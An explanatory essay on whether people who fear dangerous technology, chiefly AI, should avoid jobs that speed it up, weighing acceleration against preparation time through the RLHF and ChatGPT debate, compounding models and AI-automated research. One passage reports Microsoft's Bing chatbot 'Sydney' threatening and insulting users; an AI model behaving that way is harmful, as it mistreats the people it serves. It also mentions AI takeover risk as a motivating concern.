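# Should people worried about a dangerous technology avoid working on it? The acceleration objection and the case against it

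## The argument, its premises and where it came from

The acceleration objection is the argument that people who fear a dangerous technology should stay out of the field that develops it, because their work would bring the danger sooner. Most of the debate concerns artificial intelligence, but the argument also applies to synthetic biology (the design and construction of organisms and their genes) and whole brain emulation (running a copy of a brain's workings on a computer). It is addressed to a *concerned person*, someone who thinks the technology could cause a catastrophe and wants to prevent it.

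Suppose a computer science graduate believes that advanced AI could kill a great many people, perhaps everyone, and a leading AI company offers them a job on the team that trains its next model. The job pays well, would teach the graduate how the most powerful systems work, and might lead to a post in safety research. A friend objects that every good engineer who joins helps the company reach dangerous AI sooner, and nobody yet knows how to control it.

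### The premises

Written out in full, the friend's argument runs like this:

1. The graduate's work speeds up the field.
2. A faster field leaves less *preparation time*, the time left to make the technology safe, and to build rules and defences, before it becomes dangerous.
3. Less preparation time raises the risk of a catastrophe.
4. Nothing the work achieves makes up for this.
5. So the graduate should stay out.

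Premises 1 to 3 show only that the job does some harm. Suppose the graduate's work gives the world one day less to prepare, which adds three in a million to the chance of a catastrophe. Suppose the graduate also finds a serious flaw in the company's safety tests, and fixing it lowers that chance by ten in a million. Premises 1 to 3 are then all true, but the job has made the world safer. So someone can accept that acceleration is harmful and still reject the argument by denying premise 4. Other critics deny that acceleration does any harm, and that objection needs different evidence.

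Careful defenders of the objection know they need premise 4. The career-advice charity 80,000 Hours asked experts whether people who want to reduce AI risk should take jobs that advance the technology, and published eleven replies in *Anonymous advice*. One respondent wrote that the main effect of such work is to hasten the destruction of everything, and that this effect "completely" dominates the benefits, such as a better view of current research or some influence on colleagues. Another thought the simple argument was right on average about the direction of the effect, but so crude that it is barely useful even as a rule of thumb. The charity's career guide, *Should you work at a frontier AI company?* (2023), falls between these views. It calls the argument "very powerful" and advises against work whose primary effect is to speed up the arrival of AI that could transform the world, but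 it allows that a particular role's benefits can outweigh the harm.

Some people reach the conclusion without premise 4. They hold that it is never acceptable to speed up AI while nobody has a plan for making it safe, whatever good the work might do. But taken literally, this rule also forbids safety research that happens to help the field along, and several of the objection's best-known defenders want that research to continue.

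The remaining premises are less obvious than they look. How much the graduate speeds up the field depends on the job and on *replacement*, the degree to which someone else would have done the same work. The argument concerns work on *capabilities*, meaning what an AI system can do, rather than *alignment*, the attempt to make a system do what people intend. The two are hard to separate because safety research can also advance capabilities, an effect here called *spillover*. In 2023, for example, researchers argued over whether training models on human feedback, a safety technique, had sped up the whole field.

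Premise 2, that a faster field leaves less preparation time, can fail because of an *overhang*, meaning unused potential in hardware, money or known methods that someone could later exploit in a sudden jump. If computer chips keep improving while AI research stands still, the eventual catch-up may be abrupt, and a slowdown now would provide less useful time than it seemed to. Whether lost time raises the risk depends largely on how much of safety research is *serial work*, whose steps must follow one another, so that adding people cannot replace time. If none of the research were serial, the world could make up for a lost month by hiring more researchers.

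### From Bostrom's proposal to a rule about careers

The idea behind the objection goes back to a 2002 paper on threats to human survival, in which the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't prevent the development of a feasible technology that promises large profits. The world has many independent powers and little surveillance, so someone would evade a ban, at least where the technology needs no rare materials or large factories. An imperfect ban may be good enough for ozone-destroying chemicals, but not for a microscopic machine that copies itself in the wild, because a single violation could wipe out humanity. On this view, people can still change how fast technologies develop and perhaps the order in which they arrive.

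Bostrom recommended *differential technological development*, that is, slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up beneficial ones, especially those that protect against the dangers of other technologies. In biology, that meant promoting vaccines, drugs, protective gear and sensors, and delaying biological weapons for as long as possible.

In *Notes on Differential Technological Development*, the physicist and writer Michael Nielsen (2024) went through the 2002 passage line by line and thought it too dismissive of bans. He pointed out that a lock on the front door is worth having even though it won't stop a determined burglar. He also suggested that public opposition had stopped or long delayed some kinds of nuclear technology simply by making them expensive to develop. If that is right, commercial potential depends partly on public opinion and policy, and Bostrom was too pessimistic about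 holding back lucrative technologies.

Nielsen was more struck that Bostrom's list of technologies to speed up included superintelligence, an intellect far beyond the best human minds. Bostrom reasoned that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence at some point anyway, and that having it early would help against other threats, above all nanotechnology. Nielsen suspected that few people would now count work on superintelligence as protective. The acceleration objection therefore descends from a proposal that originally recommended faster AI. The principle of slowing dangerous technologies and speeding up protective ones is no help until somebody has decided which are which, and Nielsen's other examples suggest that this is often hard. A missile shield, for instance, looks defensive, but a country that feels safe behind one may be more willing to strike first.

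Bostrom returned to the subject in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, in passages collected in the online summary *Differential technological development*. He considered a complaint that scientists often make when someone proposes to cut their funding: if a technology is feasible, somebody will develop it regardless, so restraint is futile. Bostrom granted that all important capabilities will arrive eventually, unless research more or less ceases, but replied that it still matters when a technology arrives, who develops it and in what circumstances. He also observed that scientists almost never use the futility argument against an increase in their own funding. He imagined a scientist who announces that a device will soon destroy the world, and adds: "Fortunately, we got the grant to build it!" Someone who reasons that the harm will come anyway, and that they might as well collect the reward,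 is in the same position.

By then other writers had applied the proposal to AI. In a 2012 paper, Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon recommended "differential intellectual progress", which meant giving priority to intellectual progress that reduces risk over intellectual progress that increases it. Both were then at what is now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that studies the dangers of advanced AI. They wrote of intellectual progress rather than technology because they thought a good outcome from AI depended partly on solving problems in decision theory and the theory of value, and such solutions are not technologies. For AI, they advised that safety work should outpace capabilities work, so that the first superhuman AI would be safe. This meant holding back capabilities research, which Bostrom had been content to encourage in 2002.

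In a post clarifying these terms, the research group Convergence Analysis tentatively suggested that advancing protective work may often be better than obstructing risky work, because people generally like new technology and resist attempts to cut off money or knowledge.

All of this was advice to funders, governments and research communities. Bostrom remarked that how far "we" can alter the pace of technology depends on who "we" are. A graduate controls only one career and can't cut a field's funding as a government can. The acceleration objection takes Bostrom's advice about slowing dangerous technology and applies it to that one career. But his advice to speed up protection may be a reason to take the same job, if the company does the best safety research.

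### The objection in plain words

Nate Soares of MIRI gave a plain modern statement of the argument in *Request* (2023), which called pushing the frontier of AI capabilities "highly anti-social" and asked the people doing it to stop. He expected that if anyone builds AGI (artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human intellectual abilities or more) before people understand what they are doing, it will kill everyone at once. He did not want the stop to be permanent, because he thinks it is imperative to build AGI eventually. He aimed the request at people who advance capabilities directly and as an end in itself, not at alignment researchers who sometimes advance them as a regrettable side effect.

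The comments beneath the post show that its limits are hard to apply. One reader, who was struggling to find a job in AI safety, asked whether it was also off limits to build web pages for OpenAI, work on infrastructure for a company behind the leaders, join a hedge fund that invests in AI, or do non-AI engineering at Google. Another answered that making products with existing models was fine, but that nobody should do even web or infrastructure work for a company at the frontier. A third complained that the exemption for side effects was so comfortable that no reader would recognise themselves as a culprit. Soares agreed that some people would present capabilities research as alignment, but thought plenty of others did capabilities research openly and were worth asking to stop.

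Calls to leave the industry have since become more prominent. In October 2026 Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of the methods behind current AI, published an open letter to researchers, *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies* (2026). He admitted that for years he had played down colleagues' warnings, believing what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. A month earlier a researcher at Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, had resigned with a public warning. *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reported that important staff who stayed at the company publicly endorsed the view that AI companies may be racing towards catastrophe. Those colleagues evidently did not think the danger alone obliged them to leave.

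### Three ways to slow a field

The objection is easy to confuse with the broader case for slowing AI down. *I Would Have Solved Alignment*, a 2023 essay by a critic of the objection, usefully separates the methods of slowing AI down by whom they affect.

| Method | Whom it slows | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Government enforcement | Everyone under the law, worried or not | A ban on models above a certain size |
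| Voluntary coordination | Developers who worry about the risk and agree to wait | Several leading companies halt capabilities work together |
| Individual withdrawal | Only the person who withdraws | A graduate turns down the job |

The objection recommends *withdrawal*, which is an individual's choice not to enter a field, to leave it, or not to publish in it, for fear of speeding it up. Organisations sometimes practise withdrawal too. In 2018, for example, MIRI decided to keep most of its research results private by default. Withdrawal is different from *agreed slowdown*, in which laws or mutual commitments delay many developers at once.

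The difference matters because withdrawal removes only the people who care about the danger. The essay concluded that as long as experts disagree about the risk, withdrawal can slow AI only a little and cannot stop it. Brian Tomasik had raised a related worry ten years earlier in the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project* (2013). He favoured slower technology in general, so that society's wisdom could catch up, but warned that if only thoughtful people slow down, they become less likely to win the race. Neither point counts against a law that also binds careless people.

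It follows that a person can, without contradiction, campaign for an agreed slowdown and take the job. Many seem to do both. More than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026. In the passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, they wrote that competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools for pacing frontier AI development as a whole.

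### The comparison

Premise 4, that nothing the work achieves makes up for the harm, is a claim about relative size, so the way to test it is to compare two quantities:

**benefit of the work** against **days of acceleration × harm per day**

The benefit is how much more the person's work reduces the risk of catastrophe than their best job elsewhere would. The days of acceleration are the number of days by which the work brings the danger forward, after allowing for replacement. The harm per day is the risk that each lost day of preparation adds. Multiplying the days of acceleration by the harm per day gives the *break-even benefit*, the smallest reduction in risk that would offset the harm from acceleration.

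GiveWell's *Differential technological development*, a 2015 post for the Open Philanthropy Project, a grant-making organisation, supposes that twenty more years of safety research would cut the risk of extinction from AI from 5% to 2.5%. Each year of preparation then lowers the risk by 0.125 percentage points on average, or about 3.4 in a million per day. A job that brings AI forward by one day must therefore lower the risk by about 3.4 in a million to make up for the lost preparation, and a job that brings it forward by a week must lower it by about 24 in a million.

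Those inputs were illustrative, and the 5% came from a survey at a 2008 conference. Someone who puts the risk at 20%, and thinks two more years would halve it, gets about 137 in a million per day, forty times as much. The post also estimated that each year of earlier arrival would cut other extinction risks by about 0.164 percentage points, assuming that safe advanced AI would almost eliminate them. On the post's own numbers, earlier arrival is therefore slightly good overall, and the harm per day is negative. The multiplication also treats every day as equally valuable, though a day close to the arrival of dangerous AI may be worth far more than a day now.

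The comparison determines the order in which to test the premises. The days of acceleration come first, because if the graduate's work does not speed up the field, there is no harm to make up for. Next comes the harm of lost preparation time, along with the possibility that an overhang or other risks make an earlier arrival no worse or even better. Premises 2 and 3 depend on this step. Premise 4 depends on what concerned people achieve inside the field, through their influence or through safety research that may have spillover of its own. Rival developers, fellow refusers and governments can change any of these quantities by how they respond, so the graduate has to include their behaviour in the estimate before answering the company. The same comparison applies to synthetic biology and whole brain emulation, but a concerned person would have to estimate every quantity afresh.

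## Estimating how much one person's work speeds up a field

Nobody can rerun the history of AI without a particular researcher to see how much later things would happen, so any estimate of how many days that person sped it up has to combine several rough guesses. The estimate starts with the person's share of the total effort, adjusts for diminishing returns and the chance that someone else would have done the same work, and then adds any acceleration the work causes indirectly by attracting publicity and investment.

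### The direct effect

Suppose 3,000 people do research that advances AI at the frontier, and the graduate becomes an average one of them. Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who used to work at OpenAI, guessed in 2023 that capabilities research made up less than 30% of what brings advanced AI closer. The rest included better chips, experience with products and a growing supply of skilled people. He was commenting on *Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve*, an essay by researchers at the AI safety company Conjecture. On his figure, the graduate supplies at most 0.01% of the total effort. If progress rose in proportion to effort, the field would move faster by that percentage while the graduate worked there. After three years it would be ahead by 0.01% of that time, or about 2.6 hours.

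Progress usually rises by less than effort does. Researchers duplicate one another's work, share the same computers and try the most promising ideas first. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a model by the AI researcher Ryan Greenblatt in which the pace of software progress is proportional to

**labour^0.55 × computing power^0.45**

In this model, doubling the number of researchers without adding computers makes progress only 46% faster. One extra researcher has a little over half the effect they would have if progress were proportional to the number of researchers.

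The next deduction is for replacement. If the graduate turns the job down, the company hires another candidate, and the field loses only the difference between what the two would contribute. But that candidate may leave another job that someone else has to fill. The field's loss is almost nothing when many able applicants are waiting, and much larger when they are scarce. Replacement is also likely to make up for less of the loss when the person has rare skills, since the next candidate is further behind them.

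The table applies these steps to two imaginary people. The shares and replacement figures are guesses, so a reader who knows a particular job should use their own estimates.

| Step | Average researcher | Unusually influential researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Share of total effort | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 500 |
| Three years' work, if progress rises in step with effort | 2.6 hours | 2.2 days |
| After halving for diminishing returns | 1.3 hours | 1.1 days |
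| Replacement | 80% | 50% |
| Direct acceleration | 16 minutes | 13 hours |

Christiano once made a similar guess about himself. He supposed that his work at OpenAI from 2017 to 2020 put him among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI, though not among the top ten. He thought he had sped up progress by a few tenths of a percent over that period, and perhaps brought powerful AI forward by a few days. These figures are consistent, since 0.3% of three or four years is three or four days. He called them wild guesses, but they suggest that even someone near the top of the field may have a direct effect of only days, and that most people's will be far smaller.

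The effect of an idea has to be estimated differently from the effect of a job. If someone discovers a method a year before anybody else would have, they speed up advanced AI only by the extra progress the field makes that year because it has the method, rather than by a full year. That extra progress can be close to nothing if nobody can use the method yet.

Christiano and the Conjecture researchers disagreed about one such case, chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets better answers from a language model by having it write out its reasoning step by step. According to the Conjecture essay, a small circle of people around the text game AI Dungeon knew the trick for a few years before it became widely known, and this delay drastically slowed progress. Christiano doubted that the delay had mattered at all. He thought the trick caught on when models became good enough to benefit from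 it, and that people inside the labs had discussed it many times by then. If he is right, the AI Dungeon players would hardly have sped up progress by publishing what they knew immediately.

The Conjecture researchers also argued more generally against assuming replacement. Few researchers were at the cutting edge, and before ChatGPT they were under little market pressure, so the rest might have missed an idea that seemed obvious to one of them. This argument is stronger for 2019 than for 2026, when companies with enormous budgets are searching for the same improvements.

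OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) provides some evidence on how quickly a company redirects its resources. In August, new security rules restricted work on the company's Astra model. In the reinforcement learning work that OpenAI analysed, the computing power going to models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but researchers made up about 85% of the fall by shifting work to other models. A person who withdraws from a company also frees computing power, and colleagues probably have uses for it. The episode doesn't show that the substitute experiments were equally valuable, so 85% is probably too high as an estimate of how much *progress* the company recovered.

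### RLHF and the release of ChatGPT

Indirect effects are small for most jobs, but occasionally they are much larger than anything in the table. The best-documented dispute about such a case concerns reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF).

A language model that has only learned to predict text will continue a prompt in any way that seems likely, which is often unhelpful. To improve it with RLHF, developers ask people to compare or rate several of its answers. They train a second model to predict their judgments and adjust the first model to give answers that the second one scores highly. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, which it released in November 2022.

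Christiano worked on RLHF because the more ambitious ways of making AI safe that interested him also depended on learning from expensive human judgements. Most researchers he talked to before 2017 thought this impractical, and he wanted to show that it could be done. In early 2023 he defended the decision against people who thought the work had done more harm than good. He argued that RLHF had made little difference to the commercial value of AI so far, because simpler methods worked nearly as well, and that as RLHF became more important, somebody else would have been more certain to develop it. He expected safety researchers in general to contribute only a small part of capabilities progress, since there were few of them and they weren't trying to advance it. He also thought that holding RLHF back would have created an overhang.

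Oliver Habryka, who runs the online forum LessWrong, was baffled that anyone could say this just after the success of ChatGPT. He thought RLHF was almost the only difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3, the model OpenAI had released in 2020. He also thought ChatGPT had advanced capabilities as much as about $10 billion of extra investment would have, by starting an arms race between Google and Microsoft and raising OpenAI's valuation. He credited RLHF with most of that effect.

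Christiano at first found the figure totally unreasonable. People had underestimated what language models could do, and he thought they would have realized this by the release of GPT-4 at the latest. He added that if every notable event in AI were given this much credit, the total would far exceed the amount by which investment could plausibly have varied.

Habryka then explained his number. He guessed that total investment in AI in 2023, including internal spending by large companies such as Google, was between $200 billion and $500 billion. He thought it could easily have been 50% higher or lower, and that about half of that variation depended on how well particular products did. That half comes to between $50 billion and $125 billion, and ChatGPT, by far the most successful product, would need to account for only 8 to 20% of it for his number to be right.

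On this broad definition of investment, Christiano was probably willing to agree that ChatGPT had added $10 billion, or 2 to 5%. He also withdrew part of his objection about the credits. Independent influences partly cancel, so their squares add up, and a hundred influences of $10 billion each would produce a typical total swing of $100 billion, not $1,000 billion.

He then converted the money into time, which is what the acceleration objection needs:

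- A rise of 2 to 5% in total investment might bring AGI one to two weeks sooner.
- If the rise lasted only a single year, the effect would be less than a week.
- Not releasing ChatGPT at all would have delayed AGI by one to four weeks.

For the second figure, two to five per cent of a year is between one week and two and a half weeks, so Christiano was assuming that extra money produces less than a proportional amount of progress. The table above includes the same allowance for diminishing returns.

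Habryka's own estimate was 8 to 16 weeks. He expected much of the new money to fund work aimed directly at AGI, and guessed that this made each new dollar three to five times as harmful as the average dollar spent on AI. He also thought the increase in spending would lead to further increases, and that ChatGPT might have made competition between companies much worse. He worried more about the number of companies entering the race than about the weeks lost, because Microsoft and Google seemed to him less careful than the existing leaders.

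Another reader thought the total was too high. He calculated that if four companies each spent $50 billion, each could hire about 55,000 people for the work, when they employed only 100,000 to 200,000 people in all. He guessed that the major companies would spend $50 billion combined. An extra $10 billion would then be a fifth of their spending, and Christiano's conversion would be too low. But the $10 billion was a share of Habryka's larger total, so a smaller total would shrink it too, and the percentage is probably more reliable than the dollar figure.

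Even on the higher estimate, one researcher's effect is modest. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's effect. Half of Christiano's estimate of that effect is half a week to two weeks, and half of Habryka's is four to eight weeks. If Christiano deserved a fifth of the credit for RLHF, he brought AGI forward by less than a day at the low end and 11 days at the high end. These figures don't account for the possibility that the world would have had a ChatGPT without RLHF, or RLHF without Christiano.

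### Would imitation have worked as well?

The main alternative to RLHF was imitation learning, or supervised fine-tuning, in which developers train a model on examples of good answers. Christiano believed a ChatGPT trained this way on good conversations would have had a very similar effect. Habryka believed such a model would have been harder to control, and that earlier chatbots had failed mainly because companies couldn't stop them from saying offensive things.

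OpenAI had already released two models that allowed a partial comparison: text-davinci-002, trained on answers that people rated highly, and text-davinci-003, trained with RLHF. Christiano had seen side-by-side tests that favoured the RLHF model by a real but modest margin. But OpenAI may have changed other things between the two, including the data, so the margin could overstate or understate RLHF's effect. Average quality may also be the wrong measure. One participant suspected that RLHF does little to improve good answers but much more to prevent terrible ones, which matter a great deal to a company deciding whether to launch a product.

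In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine Bing. It became notorious for threatening and insulting users, and for calling itself Sydney. Habryka cited the writer Gwern Branwen's guess that Microsoft had used the next best method after RLHF. If so, he said, the choice between the two methods determined whether the product could make money.

Christiano replied that Microsoft had simply trained Sydney badly. For example, Sydney repeated itself a lot, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early-2022 chatbot LaMDA didn't, even though neither used RLHF. Habryka conceded that poor data might be to blame, but offered to bet that even with more imitation learning, Sydney would still have far worse failures than ChatGPT.

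Bing's chatbot is weak evidence for either side. Nobody in the discussion knew how Microsoft had trained it, and one bad chatbot can't show how good a carefully made one would have been. Bing does count somewhat against Christiano's claim that hackier methods could easily fix the obvious problems, since a company with strong reasons to fix them launched a product that still had them.

They also disagreed about who else would have developed RLHF. Christiano thought John Schulman, whose team he believed had built ChatGPT, would have turned to language models anyway and done RLHF or something equally good. Habryka answered that Schulman was himself motivated by safety and might have held back if someone had argued forcefully that RLHF would speed up commercial AI. Habryka would have been more persuaded by an RLHF team with no connection to Christiano.

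Habryka made another point, which applies to anyone who argues that someone else would have done the work anyway. He said that, over the years, the people who told him others would soon have done RLHF had also told him that their own work on it made an important difference. Both claims can be true, but only to a limited extent. If somebody else would have done the same research a month later, the researcher causes a month's worth of the harm and can claim only a month's worth of the good. Christiano accepted that timing was most of what was at stake, and said that the main effect of anything in science and engineering is that things get done sooner or differently.

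### Do small early gains compound?

Estimates like these assume that a small acceleration stays small. The Conjecture researchers thought this was a mistake because progress in AI looks exponential, and raising an exponential curve slightly at an early stage can have large consequences later. They drew two rising curves, one starting slightly above the other, and a horizontal line for the first AI capable of killing everyone. The higher curve crossed the line much sooner.

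Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, replied that the drawing showed a large head start, equal to the progress everyone else combined would make in a third to a half of the time remaining. Another commenter calculated that the higher curve had gained a whole doubling at once.

Shah's main argument was that if capabilities grow exponentially, the work brings AGI forward only by the time the rest of the field would have needed to make the same progress, and compounding does not increase that amount.

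The result holds for more than exponential growth. Let *C* be the level of capabilities, and suppose the rate of progress depends only on that level, so that d*C*/d*t* = *f*(*C*). Getting from today's level *C₀* to a dangerous level *C\** then takes

**T = ∫ d*C* / *f*(*C*), from *C₀* to *C\****

Now suppose that somebody's discovery lifts the field at once from *C₀* to *C₁*. The remaining time is the same integral starting from *C₁*, and the time saved is the part that has dropped out:

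**time saved = ∫ d*C* / *f*(*C*), from *C₀* to *C₁***

A discovery that moves the field from *C₀* to *C₁* brings dangerous AI forward by exactly the time the field would have taken to cover that distance without it. The path to dangerous AI consists of many small steps, and how long each takes depends on how advanced the field is when it gets there. The discovery removes the first few steps and doesn't change how long the others take.

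With exponential growth, *f*(*C*) = *kC*, and a discovery that raises capabilities from *C₀* to *C₁* saves a time of ln(*C₁*/*C₀*)/*k*. If capabilities double every year, a discovery that raises them by 5% saves about 26 days, whether danger is two years away or twenty. The difference between capabilities with and without the discovery grows over time, but the time saved stays the same.

The Conjecture researchers replied that their drawing was only an illustration, and gave another example. If a discovery today attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, and this compounds at 20% a year, it comes to far more than $2 billion after ten years. Shah asked why they were measuring in dollars. The extra money would indeed grow to about $12 billion. But if total investment is $200 billion and also grows by 20% a year, the extra money remains 1% of the total, and investment reaches any given level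 only about 20 days earlier than it otherwise would.

Compounding doesn't matter even under hyperbolic growth, in which the growth rate keeps rising, as long as the rate depends only on the level, because the derivation doesn't depend on the shape of *f*. One commenter who agreed with Shah about exponentials had wondered whether hyperbolic growth might be different.

However, the assumption can fail in two ways, which push the estimate in opposite directions. Some things that speed up AI, such as training new staff and building chip factories, take years whatever AI can do in the meantime. If these alone double the pace of progress by the time AI becomes dangerous, a discovery worth a month of progress at today's pace will bring dangerous AI only about two weeks closer, because the same progress would take half as long at the final pace. Christiano had something like this in mind when he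 guessed that making AI look a year better now would bring the end point forward by only half a year.

A researcher at AI Impacts, a group that studies the history of technology, gave a reason to be cautious about that guess. In unpublished data on past advances in AI and other technologies, a large advance seemed to have no effect on the proportional rate of progress afterwards. If so, the field keeps the whole gain from a jump instead of losing half of it to slower progress later. The finding also counts against the idea that jumps speed up later progress. The data set was small and the researcher stressed that the work was very preliminary, so it is only weak evidence.

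The other failure is more serious, and it is the best version of the Conjecture researchers' worry. Some events change a field's growth rate, not just its level. If ChatGPT brought in companies and investors who would otherwise have stayed away, and they remain, the field moves faster every year from then on. Suppose dangerous AI is ten years away and the growth rate rises permanently by 2%, say from 50% a year to 51%. The ten years shrink by a factor of 1.02, to about 9.8, so dangerous AI arrives about ten weeks sooner. If the same rise lasts only one year, it arrives one week sooner. It therefore matters a great deal whether extra investment is permanent, and this is part of why Habryka's estimate was several times Christiano's.

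An ordinary engineer rarely changes a field's growth rate permanently. Someone who founds a company, launches a famous product or persuades a government to fund the field might, so the table's estimates of hours and minutes don't apply to that person. The Conjecture researchers added that small accelerations quickly add up if every safety researcher excuses their own. Whether that happens depends on how other people behave.

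### When AI does part of the research

The exchanges above date from 2023, when people did nearly all the research. Since then companies have handed part of it to AI agents, which carry out tasks on their own. In September 2026 OpenAI reported that its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every day of human labour. OpenAI's *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (2026) estimates that by October agents finished, without help, 46% of the two-to-four-hour research tasks they were given, up from 23% in March.

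By a simple head count, agents now supply about three quarters of the labour, which cuts the graduate's share to a quarter of what it was, but agents and people do different work. High-level planning made up very little of what OpenAI's agents produced, and people stepped in at least once in more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks that the agents completed successfully. Udinmwen (2026) reported in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the agents succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs but failed at 75% of those that involved writing the code that runs finished models.

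The graduate's effect therefore depends more on the task than it used to. If the job is to watch training runs, an agent can do most of it, so a graduate who turns it down is almost fully replaced. If the job is something agents do badly, the graduate may matter more than before. OpenAI expects the tasks that are hardest to automate to take up a growing share of researchers' effort and to become the bottleneck. When agents finish everything else quickly and only the human work holds up progress, progress can rise almost in proportion to human effort, and there is less reason to halve the estimate for diminishing returns.

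This may not last. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models research as many tasks that all need doing, some of which only humans can do. In the model, better AI makes the remaining people more valuable by letting each computer do more research, but it also shrinks the share of human-only tasks, leaving people less and less to do.

How quickly that happens is disputed. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared data from inside OpenAI with a popular method that uses benchmark scores to predict how long a task an AI can complete. At an 80% success rate, the predicted task lengths were 33 times too long for OpenAI and 41 times too long for Google. On this evidence, companies will need human researchers for longer than the benchmarks suggest, so a concerned person's choice to join or withdraw will continue to have some effect.

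The speed-up is nonetheless substantial. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). According to the summary in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026), Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before, and METR tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI assistance. The estimated speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check the central conclusion.

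Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, argues that if AI has doubled the overall pace of AI progress, it must have made individual researchers much more than twice as productive. Progress comes from more computing power for training as well as from better algorithms, so algorithms must be improving two to three times as fast as before. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and computing power for experiments matter equally, researchers must be getting through four to nine times as much work, which is the square of the speedup in algorithms. Cotra raised this estimate to about ten times because new ideas are getting harder to find.

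Days of acceleration depend on the graduate's *share* of the effort. If agents help everyone equally, that share doesn't change, so the graduate doesn't speed up the field ten times as much. One ten-thousandth of the effort for three years still saves 2.6 hours before deductions, though both the field and the graduate now get more done in those hours.

Computing power is the larger uncertainty. If researchers are already queuing for chips, another researcher makes the queue longer and adds little. How much this matters depends on the elasticity of substitution, economists' measure of how easily one input can replace another. *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) estimates it for AI research using two models. In the baseline model, labour and computing power are strong substitutes, so an extra researcher can speed up progress considerably even without more chips.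 The alternative model accounts for the growing size of the experiments needed at the frontier. Its estimate of the elasticity is close to zero, which means an extra researcher adds almost nothing without more chips. The available data aren't enough to tell which model is right.

The Anthropic findings are consistent with both. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of possible bottlenecks. Tadepalli argued that a company whose researchers had become so much more productive would have bought much more computing power for their experiments. Allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration from 80% to less than half. If he is right, chips account for much of the acceleration, and adding or removing one researcher matters less than Cotra's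 figures suggest. An exception is a researcher who finds ways to learn more from each experiment, since that has the same effect as adding chips.

Automated research may seem to revive the argument about compounding, because better AI now helps to build better AI. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reviews estimates of whether progress would keep accelerating once AI did all the research. It would if a number called *r* is above 1, because AI labour would then grow faster than the difficulty of finding new ideas. The central estimates of *r* for three subfields of AI lie between 1.2 and 1.9, though they rest on limited data.

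Shah's result still holds when AI does the research, because the rate of progress still depends on the level of capabilities, and an early discovery still saves only the time the field would have needed to make it. But one of the corrections becomes weaker. Christiano expected the field to lose half of an early gain later, because progress also depended on slow processes such as training new people. As AI does more of the research, those processes matter less and more of the gain remains, unless chip production becomes the slow process that limits progress.

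The time left also limits how much one person can speed up the field. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, Forbes Australia reported, Christiano said he saw a high risk of an AI takeover within the next three years. If dangerous AI is three years away, a lasting 2% rise in the growth rate brings it forward by about three weeks instead of ten. A graduate who joins a company today would also have at most three years to speed anything up. However, those three weeks would be lost from a much shorter time to prepare.

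## Estimating the harm of lost preparation time

If dangerous AI arrives a day sooner, people lose a day in which they could have made it safer. The harm depends on what they would have done with that day and whether they could do the same work faster or later.

### What people do with the time

Technical researchers use preparation time to look for methods of making AI systems do what people intend, and to check whether those methods work. Legislators write rules and regulators learn to enforce them. Companies and governments build defences, such as secure data centres, or vaccines in case someone uses AI to design a pathogen.

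Some of this work goes ahead regardless of what AI can do, and some starts only when AI becomes alarming. *Slower tech development can be about ordering, gradualness, or distance from now* makes a similar distinction. If the technology arrives later, people already working on a risk can finish more of that work, even if the technology then develops just as abruptly.

Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026) lists what extra years would add: progress in science, philosophy and the design of institutions, time to train researchers and build organisations, and time for junior politicians to reach senior posts. It estimates that effective altruism, a movement that supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has grown by 10 to 25% a year. If safety work has long grown at that rate, the latest year always accounts for 9 to 20% of all the work done so far.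 Bringing the deadline forward by a year would therefore remove the year in which the most work would have been done.

### Work that more people cannot speed up

A company that has to test a model against thousands of known tricks can finish much sooner by hiring ten times as many testers. Hiring more people can't shorten serial work in the same way, because each step depends on the one before it.

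One of the anonymous experts consulted by 80,000 Hours gave an example. Suppose a safety problem takes 20 years to solve without AGI to study and 10 years with it, and someone destroys everything 5 years after AGI arrives. Researchers can solve half the problem in those 5 years, so they must solve the other half beforehand, which takes 10 years. If AGI arrives after 9 years instead, a twentieth of the problem is still unsolved when those 5 years end, and each further year lost leaves another twentieth unsolved.

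The expert was answering people who say that real alignment work has to wait for more capable AI. How much work is needed before AGI depends heavily on the numbers assumed. If the problem takes 20 years without AGI and *N* years with it, and humanity has *g* years to use AGI, the work needed beforehand is 20 × (1 − *g*/*N*) years, or none if that is negative.

| Time to solve the problem with AGI | Earlier work needed if humanity has 5 years | Earlier work needed if humanity has 1 year |
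|---|---|---|
| 20 years (AGI is no help) | 15 years | 19 years |
| 10 years | 10 years | 18 years |
| 5 years | None | 16 years |
| 1 year | None | None |

Someone who expects AGI to be a great help with safety research, and expects people to have time to use it, should worry much less about losing a year now.

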